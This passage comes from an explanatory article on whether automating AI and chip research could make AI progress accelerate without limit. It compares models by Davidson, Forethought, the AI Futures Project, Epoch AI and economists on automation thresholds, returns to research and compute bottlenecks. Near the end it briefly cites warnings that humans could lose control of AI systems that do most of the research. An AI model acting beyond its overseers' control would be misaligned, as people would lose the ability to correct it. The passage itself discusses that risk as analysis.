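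The comparison is between equal shares of the two fields, which may take different amounts of work to automate. Automating 1% of chip research could be much harder than automating 5% of software research, for instance if it requires running physical experiments. Chip progress also won't necessarily speed up first. In the model, the growth rate of FLOP per dollar can't double until research effort in chips has at least doubled. If AI does 10% of the tasks and the number of human researchers stays constant, doubling research effort takes ten doublings of AI labour, or about a thousandfold increase.

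### The rest of the economy

The full condition adds the economic loop:

f_Y + r_S f_S + r_H f_H + r_A f_A/(1 − α) > 1

Here f_Y is the share of tasks AI does in producing goods and services, f_A is its share of general research, r_A is the returns to that research, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other conventional capital.

Production has a weight of 1 because it doesn't depend on new ideas, which get harder to find. If AI does all the work in production, doubling AI labour eventually doubles output. If a constant fraction of output is spent on chips, the number of chips doubles too. General research also raises output, and a richer economy builds more machines, which raise output further. The factor 1/(1 − α) accounts for the effect of these extra machines. At α = 0.4, for example, it would be about 1.7.

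Davidson and colleagues estimate the whole term r_A/(1 − α) at 0.53. The thresholds follow by division:

| Where AI does a share f of the tasks | Left side of the condition | Threshold for f |
|---|---|---|
| Chip research only | 5f | 20% |
| AI software research only | f | about 100% |
| Chip and software research | 6f | 17% |
| Both, plus general research and production | 7.53f | 13% |

Most of the 13% result comes from chip research, which supplies 5 of the 7.53. If AI worked only in production and general research, the threshold would be 65%.

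In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a later summary for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues state that automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods.

 The condition gives five times. Ten is closer to the ratio between chip research and general research, which is 5/0.53, or about 9.4.

### What happens on either side of the threshold

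Automation speeds up growth even when it is well below the level that would make growth hyperbolic. If the number of human workers grows steadily and AI does the same share f of the work everywhere, the equations imply that long-run growth is (1 − f)/(1 − 7.53f) times what it would be without AI. That is about 1.5 times at 5% automation, 2.3 times at 8%, 3.6 times at 10% and 9 times at 12%. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the long-run growth rate of output.

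Even past the threshold, growth can take decades to speed up substantially. Suppose AI does 25% of chip research, above the 20% threshold, while software and the number of researchers stay fixed. The growth rate of FLOP per dollar then rises in proportion to H^0.05, so it doubles only after chips have become about a million times more cost-effective. Starting from today's 49% a year, this takes about 25 years. The equation reaches infinity after about 50 years, compared with about eight at 50% automation and about three at full automation. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity, the date at which output in the model becomes infinite.

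Today's growth rates are also far from the ratio required in the model near the threshold. With 17% automation in both fields, the two growth rates rise together only if FLOP per dollar doubles about five times for each doubling of software efficiency. At present, software efficiency doubles about four and a half times for each doubling of FLOP per dollar. If the number of human researchers stopped growing, chip progress would speed up in the model, but software progress would slow sharply before both could accelerate together. Software efficiency has grown so fast partly because research effort has grown fast, and AI doing 17% of the tasks would not replace that growth.

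### The simulations

The paper's best-known result comes from a simulation with full automation of software research and 5% automation everywhere else, which reaches a singularity in about six years. In the condition above, software contributes 1, chips 0.25, production 0.05 and general research 0.03, for a total of 1.33. Software alone would exactly meet the threshold of 1, and chip research contributes most of the remaining 0.33.

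If AI instead does the same share of tasks in every field, the singularity comes after 16 years at 15% automation and after 9 years at 20%. (These are the numbers in the figure's caption. The main text has them the other way round, which would mean that more automation delays the singularity.)

The total for 20% automation everywhere is 1.51, higher than the 1.33 for full software automation, yet the singularity comes three years later. The condition determines whether growth keeps speeding up, not how quickly. With 20% automation, AI labour has to double five times to double research effort in any field, whereas with full software automation a single doubling is enough to double software research effort.

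The two-field equations give a rough estimate of how such a scenario would change the growth of software and hardware efficiency. The calculation starts with software efficiency growing sixfold per year and FLOP per dollar growing 49% per year, with AI doing all software research and 5% of chip research. It leaves out the economic loop and holds spending and human research constant.

| Years after the start | Software efficiency doubles every | FLOP per dollar doubles every |
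|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 months | 1.7 years |
| 2 | 2 months | 1.5 years |
| 4 | 19 days | 10 months |
| 5 | 5 days | 4 months |

The solutions to the equations reach infinity after about five and a half years. Software stays far ahead of hardware throughout, even though chip research has five times the weight per task. With β_S = 1 and f_S = 1, software's own feedback exactly cancels its diminishing returns, so its growth rate is proportional to FLOP per dollar. Better chips therefore drive the acceleration, although most of the visible change is in software.

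Ordinary chip progress causes much of the early speed-up. If people did all the chip research, software efficiency would be doubling every 2.2 months after two years, compared with every 2 months in the table. Automating 5% of chip research matters more later. After five years, software efficiency would be doubling every 5 days with that automation and every 26 days without it.

By the fourth year in this calculation, software efficiency has improved by a factor of several hundred million. Nobody has shown that an improvement this large is possible, so the last two rows are better read as a description of the equations than as a forecast.

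### Chips that arrive as soon as someone designs them

The model has no delay between designing a better chip and installing it, so when chip research raises H, every dollar's worth of computing capacity immediately runs more AI workers.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains why this omission affects whether a singularity can happen, as well as when. It treats AI progress as a series of trips around a feedback loop. If each trip takes at least some fixed minimum time, only finitely many can finish before any given date. Each produces a finite improvement, so efficiency can't reach infinity in finite time, however large the improvements become. Growth can still keep accelerating, but a singularity requires the time per trip to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

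A model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff illustrates the favourable case. If AI researchers run on the chips they improve, each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next one. Doublings that take two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. But a factory doesn't speed up in this way just because its designers think faster. Some chip improvements also need new manufacturing methods. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the patterns on advanced chips, could take decades to develop.

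If the rough calculation above includes a two-year delay between chip design and use, the result changes most for chips. After five years, the FLOP per dollar of chips in use doubles every 15 months instead of every 4, and software efficiency doubles every two and a half weeks instead of every 5 days. The delay barely affects software in the first two years, because chips designed before the start are still arriving.

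According to the same work, the thresholds may be less sharp than they appear, because they assume that each growth rate is a fixed power of efficiency. With other equations, whether returns are above or below the threshold over some range doesn't determine whether growth will be explosive later. An estimate of r from past data is therefore weaker evidence about the distant future than the algebra suggests.

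### How much depends on the inputs

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their value for software returns, r_S, comes from chess programs and image recognition, not from the language models that now dominate AI. Changing this value has little effect on their main result. Doubling r_S to 2 lowers the threshold for the whole economy from 13% to 12%, and halving it to 0.5 raises the threshold to 14%. The effect on software alone is much larger. Software could accelerate at 50% automation if r_S is 2, but could not accelerate at any level of automation if r_S is 0.5.

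The value for chips has much more influence on the results. If r_H were 2.5 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 40% for chip research alone and to 20% for the whole economy. If r_H were 1, chip research would have no advantage over software, and the threshold for the whole economy would be 28%. The estimate of 5 comes from the history of chip research, and applying it to the future assumes that AI researchers will face the same returns as human researchers did. Their returns could be lower, for example, if thousands of copies of one model all overlook the same idea, or higher if the copies share results better than competing companies do.

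The model also leaves out the conventional capital used in research, such as laboratories and test equipment, and this omission is more serious for chips than for software. If equipment did 30% of the tasks in chip research, as in Davidson's 2023 model, and the stock of equipment stayed fixed, the contribution of chip research would fall from 5f to 3.5f, where f is now the share of the remaining tasks that AI does. The threshold for chips alone would then be 29%. But a growing economy would buy more equipment, which would offset some of the loss.

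The fractions of output and labour going to each activity are also fixed. Companies that saw high returns in chip research would presumably move more AI workers into it. This could bring rapid growth forward by years, but a one-time shift would not change the thresholds, which depend on how research responds to growth in AI labour rather than on how much AI labour each field starts with.

In the model, software progress only lets the same chips run more AI workers. It doesn't make those workers more intelligent or raise the share of tasks they can do. This simplification lowers the model's estimate of growth, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes this kind of model as a lower bound for that reason. However, leaving out delays and scarce inputs raises the estimate.

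### Comparing the model with other estimates

Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, published a non-mathematical version of the argument, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which draws on work by Halperin and Houlden. It gives a probability of about 50% that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. The probability is about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, the building and running of factories. The order fits the model, but 65% is surprisingly low if one takes r_H = 5, because full automation of chip research would then exceed the threshold fivefold. The lower probability makes more sense if past returns might not continue or if something other than labour might limit chip research.

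Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the current strength of the software loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which extends the method of Davidson and colleagues and shares an author, Halperin, with that earlier paper. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on how much AI engineers report gaining from AI. The loop therefore has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain acceleration, though they find it has been getting stronger.

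That calculation leaves out any automation of chip research and the economic loop, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to be slower. If the software loop contributes 0.6 to Davidson and colleagues' condition, chip research could contribute the remaining 0.4 once AI did 8% of it. The 8% is rough because it depends on an uncertain survey-based number and an uncertain r_H. AI would have to do at least 12% of chip research for it to contribute more than software does.

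## The view that software speeds up first and may accelerate alone

The 13% threshold applies when AI does the same share of the work everywhere, but AI could do nearly all software research while people still do most chip research. Forethought expects something like this. It also sees about an even chance of what it calls a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through software gains alone, with physical compute fixed.

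This view is consistent with the mathematics of the last section, and Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden worked on both. In the condition r_S f_S + r_H f_H > 1, chip research has the larger r, but it adds little to the sum while f_H is close to zero. If f_S reaches 1 and r_S is 1.2, software meets the condition by itself. The open questions are whether f_S or f_H rises first and whether r_S is above 1.

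### Why AI should take over software research first

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill divide the work of improving AI into software, chip technology (the research and design that make each chip better) and chip production. They expect AI to automate them in that order.

Software research happens entirely on computers. An AI agent can change training code, run it and see from the score whether the change helped. Its developer can use many such automatically graded attempts to train the next model. AI companies can also study their own researchers' work directly and generate all the data they need from it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) add in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company gains a large competitive advantage by automating this work before its rivals.

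Chip researchers mostly work outside AI companies, at firms such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML. They pass on much of their specialised knowledge from master to apprentice, so AI companies have little of it to train on. Their tasks are more varied than those of software researchers, and they often need physical experiments to test ideas. Chip production speeds up last because automating it requires robots that can do everything from mining the raw materials to operating the factory, and robotics has progressed slowly.

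This argument is weaker for the parts of chip research that resemble programming. Circuit designers also work on computers, and simulations can check some of their work. Forethought itself expects that, once the quickest software gains run out, companies trying to speed up AI would turn to designing chips that existing factories can make without refitting. Software is therefore much more likely to stay ahead of new manufacturing processes than of circuit design.

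Even if AI automated software and chip research on the same day, software progress would speed up first because new chips take time to manufacture.

### What happens once AI does all the software research

The chips that train an AI able to do all software research can afterwards run a vast number of copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that these copies would amount to about 20 million human researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. They divide the roughly 10^13 tokens (pieces of words) that OpenAI alone can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI models use on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

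In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson guess that with so much extra labour, software efficiency would double every month or two instead of every six months. Progress would keep accelerating from there only if r is above 1, meaning that each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

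Eth and Davidson estimate from past data that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, where researchers can't rely on growing computing power for their experiments. The lower range includes values above and below the threshold.

Software progress can be very fast even if it is slowing down. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that it has recently improved about sixfold a year. The claim that software speeds up first is therefore much safer than the claim that it would keep accelerating alone.

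### The Davidson and Houlden model

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, simulates the years after full automation. At the start, a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The supply of computing power never grows. The model counts a software improvement as one doubling if it is as useful as having twice as many copies of the AI. Doubling training efficiency counts as two doublings, because it makes the AI more capable as well as more numerous.

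The model has four uncertain inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Gain from parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up comes from having 900 times as much labour. If progress is proportional to labour^0.5 × compute^0.5, thinking 30 times as fast makes progress 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast. Having 30 times as many copies adds a factor of only 2.8, because the copies duplicate each other's work. Together, these make progress about 15 times as fast. Surveys of small numbers of AI researchers gave figures between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements.

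The input p determines how much faster progress becomes when the number of AI researchers suddenly doubles. The pace is multiplied by 2^p, so if p is 0.3, progress is only 23% faster.

Davidson and Houlden's median for r is mostly a matter of judgment. They start from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and raise it to about 4, because better training also makes AI more capable and developers keep improving models after the main training run. They then lower it to 1.2 because the supply of chips is fixed and ideas get used up. The upward and downward adjustments are each about threefold, so slightly different guesses would put r clearly above or below 1. Davidson and Houlden's 60% probability that progress accelerates is the share of their chosen range that lies above 1.

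Each step of the simulation is one doubling of software:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

After each step, r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero at the limits of software.

Take the median value of every input. Software has recently doubled every three months in the model's units, so an eightfold speed-up means that the first doubling takes 11 days. The model attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power. Eight software doublings are therefore worth one year of overall progress, and the limits are 88 doublings away. The second doubling takes 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)), or 0.97, times as long as the first. Continuing in this way gives:

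| Doublings completed | Months since the start | r | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 days |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.06 | 9 days |
| 20 | 6.1 | 0.93 | 9 days |
| 30 | 9.4 | 0.79 | 12 days |
| 35 | 11.7 | 0.72 | 17 days |

The first year contains about 35 doublings, which is 4.4 years of overall AI progress at the recent rate. In the model, effective compute has been growing tenfold a year, so this is about a 25,000-fold rise, all from software. If FLOP per dollar kept growing 49% a year, software efficiency would double about 25 times each time FLOP per dollar doubled, compared with four and a half times now.

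Almost all the extra progress comes from the eightfold jump at the start, and very little comes from acceleration. If every doubling had taken 11 days, the year would still have contained 32 of them. r matters mainly because a low value would make the jump fade. With r at 0.6 and the other inputs unchanged, the first year brings only about 1.5 years of progress. With r at 1.2 but an initial speed-up of 2, it brings about one year, the same as now, because the faster software only makes up for the missing growth in chips.

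Forethought ran its model many times with randomly drawn inputs and found a probability of about 60% that at least three years of progress happen in one year, and 20% that at least ten years do. For the same amounts of progress in four months, the probabilities are 40% and 10%. If AI's contribution builds up gradually over five years, the probability of at least ten years of progress in one year rises from 20% to about 30%, probably because this version of the model starts with a higher r and further from the limits.

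Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Its estimate of the distance to the limits is especially speculative. The model also assumes that extra effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in the past.

### Whether each new model has to be trained from scratch

Training a leading model takes about three months, which might seem to limit how quickly the loop can repeat. If software progress ran eight times as fast as today and companies still wanted a new model after the same amount of progress, each training run would have to finish in about 11 days.

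Eth and Davidson reply that companies can improve a model without retraining it from scratch. They can give it a short round of extra training, write better prompts or build better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work with other copies of itself). When they need a new model, they can use part of their efficiency gains to shorten its training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for instance, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still give the model ten times as much effective compute. Developers would choose shorter runs if models went out of date within weeks.

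In one version of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. Each halving uses up one software doubling, so in a typical accelerating run the pace doubles after six software doublings instead of five. This changes the simulation's main probabilities by at most two percentage points.

The simulation assumes that companies can always shorten training runs by making that trade-off, so its result is less reassuring than it looks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that training time would eventually reach a minimum. Progress would accelerate as training runs got shorter, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once they reached that minimum, and slow down as software neared its limits. A minimum of a week or so would hardly affect the median path above, but a minimum of several weeks could. Chan and colleagues say it is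 unclear how far companies could shorten or avoid long training runs.

### Why the weakest loop comes first

Forethought's estimates seem to favour the loops that AI will take over last:

| Loop | Estimated r | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance when combined with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | About 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% | 90% |

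These probabilities leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. Chip production has the highest probability because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. That alone gives an r of 1, and any improvement in the robots raises r above 1, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

The software loop can speed up AI first even though it is the loop least likely to sustain itself, because r doesn't determine when AI takes over the work or how long each trip around the loop takes. If the software loop takes three months and the chip loop takes two years, software research can go around its loop eight times before the first better chip is in use. If r is below 1, those trips still happen, but progress slows down after the initial speed-up.

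The chip loops would then add to whatever software was still contributing, since the r values add. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a "bumpy" scenario in which software rapidly improves by about a factor of a thousand and then slows, and the chip loops later bring a more gradual acceleration.

Forethought's estimate of r for chip technology starts from the historical value of 5 and falls to 3, assuming that human labour makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research. Forethought then doubles the result because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI. It lowers this to 4 because ideas get used up. It lowers the estimate further, without giving a number, because some experts think current chipmaking methods are close to their limits, but it still expects r to be comfortably above 1.

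Forethought puts the combined odds at 75%. They would be higher if the loops were independent, because the chance that software or chip technology could accelerate alone would already be 82.5%, and adding their r values would raise the odds further. But the loops could fail for the same reason. If extra intelligence turns out not to help research much, all three are weaker.

### How the AI Futures Project treats hardware

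The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its *Takeoff Forecast* starts from an AI that can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster, and that is cheap enough to run in many copies. It assumes that training compute stops growing at that point, so all further progress comes from software. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, explains why the team still expected a rapid acceleration. They asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI helpers but the same computing power, and most said somewhat faster. In the forecast, these modest gains compound, and the whole process takes about a year.

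AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced that forecast and includes growth in the leading developer's computing power. New chips keep AI improving even if software progress starts to stall, so the model gives very slow outcomes less probability than the earlier one did. The newer model takes the growth in computing power as given, though, so AI speeds up software research but not chip research or production.

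The new model's forecast for software is also less optimistic. It focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, because once AI does all the coding, the computing power available for experiments becomes the main limit. If research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the last under the modellers' median inputs, though doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took only about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

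The model gives a 26% chance that AI takes less than a year to go from doing all of a company's coding to far surpassing the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, and a 43% chance that it takes less than three years. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, raises these estimates by hand to 30% and 60%, largely because AI might also automate chip research, chip production and the wider economy, which the model leaves out. The three-year estimate rises much more than the one-year estimate, as one would expect if hardware gains take longer to arrive.

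### Estimates and warnings from 2026

Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They also include Davidson and Eth, so the paper is not an independent check on Forethought's work. Chan and colleagues use estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI, and calculate that after full automation, software progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

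The calculation averages the three subfields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling then takes 2^(−0.39), or 76%, as long as the last. If the first doubling takes the current 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months, and the pace by then is more than ten times as fast.

This speed depends much more on λ than on r. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, although most models assume that extra researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 0.3, like Davidson and Houlden's p, and r stays the same, progress takes about six years to become ten times as fast. The two estimates suggest similarly fast progress, but Chan and colleagues' result depends on a high λ, while most of the speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's median case comes from a jump at the start, which Chan and colleagues leave out.

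Such progress would bring new medicines and other benefits sooner, but Chan and colleagues see three dangers. Society might not adapt in time, especially where defences depend on physical work. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people would still have to manufacture and distribute the vaccines, while a virus spreads by itself. Humans could also lose control of AI systems as they do less of the research and understand less of it. Finally, a state or company that pulled far ahead could escape the checks that others now place on it.

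Who would gain power depends partly on which loop is running. According to Forethought, an explosion in software alone would most likely start in the US and concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If the explosion also required better chips, countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power. Rapid software progress would also weaken rules that apply only to training runs above a FLOP threshold, because developers could reach the same capabilities with much smaller runs. Eth and Davidson therefore want companies to measure their software progress and report it to trusted outsiders. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that companies should also have to report how long each cycle of the loop takes.

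### Where researchers inside and outside AI companies differ

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most of those at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome, and were more sceptical about explosive growth. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the possibility of AI improving itself.

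Company researchers said they had seen AI overcome one supposed limitation after another. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI, and one said that colleagues risked being seen as crackpots if they raised the subject. Neither group is neutral. People who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, and those companies have investors to impress. The sample was also small and not random, since Field and colleagues invited 182 people and most didn't take part. The interviews are more than a year old, and AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, so the part of the path that looked clearest in 2025 is largely complete.

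Both groups expected the remaining part to be harder. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and many thought the ideas would be harder for AI. Two thought the real problem was telling good ideas from bad ones, which even experts with decades of experience find hard. Computing power was the most frequently mentioned limit, coming up in 11 of the interviews.

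## The view that scarce inputs keep both speed-ups small

Several economists and some authors at Epoch AI doubt that extra AI labour could speed up research as much as the models in the last three sections suggest, because other inputs would remain scarce. Adding a million AI researchers doesn't give a company more chips. Software researchers have to run a new training method to find out whether it works, so they may run short of computing power long before they run short of ideas. Chip researchers need factories to make test chips and instruments to measure them. In both fields, AI may also leave some tasks to people for a long time.

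None of them forecasts FLOP per dollar and software efficiency side by side, but their argument applies to both. It mainly assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, which means that the scarcest input limits output.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call tasks "weak links" when production needs all of them and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both economists at Stanford, use a σ of 0.3. They ask what would happen to the American economy if machines became infinitely good at some of its tasks and nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of

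(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for today. Software accounts for about 2%, so infinitely productive software would add less than 1% to GDP at σ = 0.3, and 2% at σ = 0.5. Even if machines became infinitely good at cognitive work worth a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti find a similar pattern in the past. If American businesses had automated nothing after 1950, while the machines they already had kept improving, they estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Most of the gain came from giving machines new tasks, because machines improve quickly and people improve slowly. The 87% is shaky because it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how much businesses automated in each period, a method Jones and Tonetti call heroic. The figure also falls to 57% if σ is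 0.1 instead of 0.3.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a laboratory that can divide a fixed budget freely between people and machines. About two-thirds of research spending in rich countries goes to people, leaving a third for machines, buildings and materials. At σ = 0.5, the laboratory would make progress 2.25 times as fast if its machines became infinitely good at everything they already do. But AI can't replace a microscope or a particle accelerator, and if it can do only half of the non-human work, the limit is 1.44 times.

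The limits are much higher once AI also takes over human tasks. If infinitely good machines do a quarter of what people do now, progress can be up to 4 times as fast, and if they do 90%, up to 225 times. In the 90% case, people keep a tenth of the tasks that make up two-thirds of today's spending. That leaves them with 1/15 of spending, and the limit is 15². These limits assume that all the equipment has become infinitely good too. If half of the non-human work stays as it is, the unimproved tasks in the 90% case account for 1/15 + 1/6 = 7/30 of spending, and the limit is (30/7)², or about 18.

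Weak links don't always keep speed-ups small. In this model, how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them, and the need for a modest amount of ordinary equipment can remove most of the gain from automating nearly all the human work.

The evidence that σ is about 0.5 in research is indirect. Benjamin Jones takes this figure from his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found σ below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median one, but they compared teams of different people, and replacing people with machines may work differently. Jones also observes that computers do the arithmetic of a statistical analysis vastly faster than a person could, yet economics has not advanced nearly as fast.

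### How much faster software research could go on fixed compute

Epoch AI applied this argument to AI software research, and Tom Davidson quoted and answered it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His version of the argument gives computing power and labour equal weight:

pace of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Today's amount of each input counts as 1, and ρ is the substitution parameter from the 2023 model, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, labour^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed at 1, only (½)^(1/ρ) remains, so unlimited AI labour can make progress at most 2^(−1/ρ) times as fast as today. The formula gives these speed-ups:

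| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling on the speed-up somewhere between 2-fold and 100-fold. Epoch AI used a σ of 0.7, an estimate of how easily American manufacturers can replace workers with machines. It concluded that an acceleration through software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

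The ceilings also depend on giving the two inputs equal weight. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, the ceiling falls to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2, 2.25 at −0.5 and 1.5 at −1.

Fixed compute can stop the acceleration without imposing any ceiling. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, also consider σ = 1, where more labour always helps. Labour has a weight of a third, so each doubling of AI labour adds only a third of a doubling to research effort, and r has to exceed 3 instead of 1 for progress to keep accelerating. Their estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are all below 3. Forethought only halved its original range for r, 1 to 4, to allow for fixed compute. Dividing that range by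 three would give about 0.33 to 1.33, which is mostly below the original threshold of 1.

Ho and Whitfill have little confidence in their estimates of r. AI companies borrow ideas from academics, whose numbers and computing power have probably grown more slowly than the companies' own. Counting the academics would lower the estimated growth of research effort and so raise the estimates of r.

### Davidson's replies

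Davidson accepts that compute could become a bottleneck but thinks numbers from the wider economy exaggerate the problem. Those numbers are hard to estimate, and they mostly come from settings where the ratio of labour to machines varied by about a factor of two. Full automation could change the ratio of AI labour to compute by a factor of thousands or more, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

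The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, but automated researchers would also become smarter and faster. This might help more when compute is short, because a better researcher wastes fewer experiments. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee.

Another of Davidson's replies draws on earlier work by Charles Jones, who is now one of the main proponents of weak links. Over long periods, σ for labour and capital looks close to 1. Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because producers eventually invent methods that suit whatever inputs they have plenty of. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI researchers could make this kind of adjustment in days or weeks instead of decades. They might find a way of improving AI that needs few large experiments,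 such as building better tools around existing models, and one such method would be enough. Jones and Tonetti partly agree, since labour and capital replace each other more easily in their model when producers have time to automate new tasks. But this depends on automation succeeding, and the speed at which AI researchers could reorganise their work is a guess.

Davidson also thinks the low ceilings are implausible in themselves. At ρ = −0.4, trillions of superintelligent researchers could make software progress no more than six times as fast as today. He finds any ceiling below ten times today's pace hard to believe, because these researchers could gain so much by designing better experiments, running them at smaller scale and stopping the bad ones early. His view comes from conversations with AI researchers and his own reasoning, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

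His most important reply is that software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. It can also run twice as many AI researchers. Because both inputs double together, the value of σ no longer matters, and progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1.

This works only if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, better algorithms don't let a company run more of them, because they make the experiments and the training runs more effective in the same proportion. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. Software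 progress didn't slow down during that time. This is good evidence that researchers can learn a lot from smaller experiments, but scale-dependent improvements such as the Transformer would have looked less impressive in a small test.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He thinks its exact value within that range makes little difference early on, but with a thousand times the labour, progress is already three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

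### What AI companies' spending suggests

Parker Whitfill has also tried to measure σ in AI research directly. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If a company can easily replace researchers with compute, it should respond by buying much more compute per researcher. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, it shouldn't. For companies that keep their costs as low as possible,

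ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. Whitfill and Wu estimate it at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This would make compute and labour good substitutes.

They then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they define as its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. Theory rules out a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because the price of a unit of compute fell, but training runs grew so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

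The disagreement matters because σ determines what it takes for software progress to keep accelerating on fixed compute. In the notation of the research equation, with γ (gamma) as the weight of compute, Whitfill and Wu's conditions are:

| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
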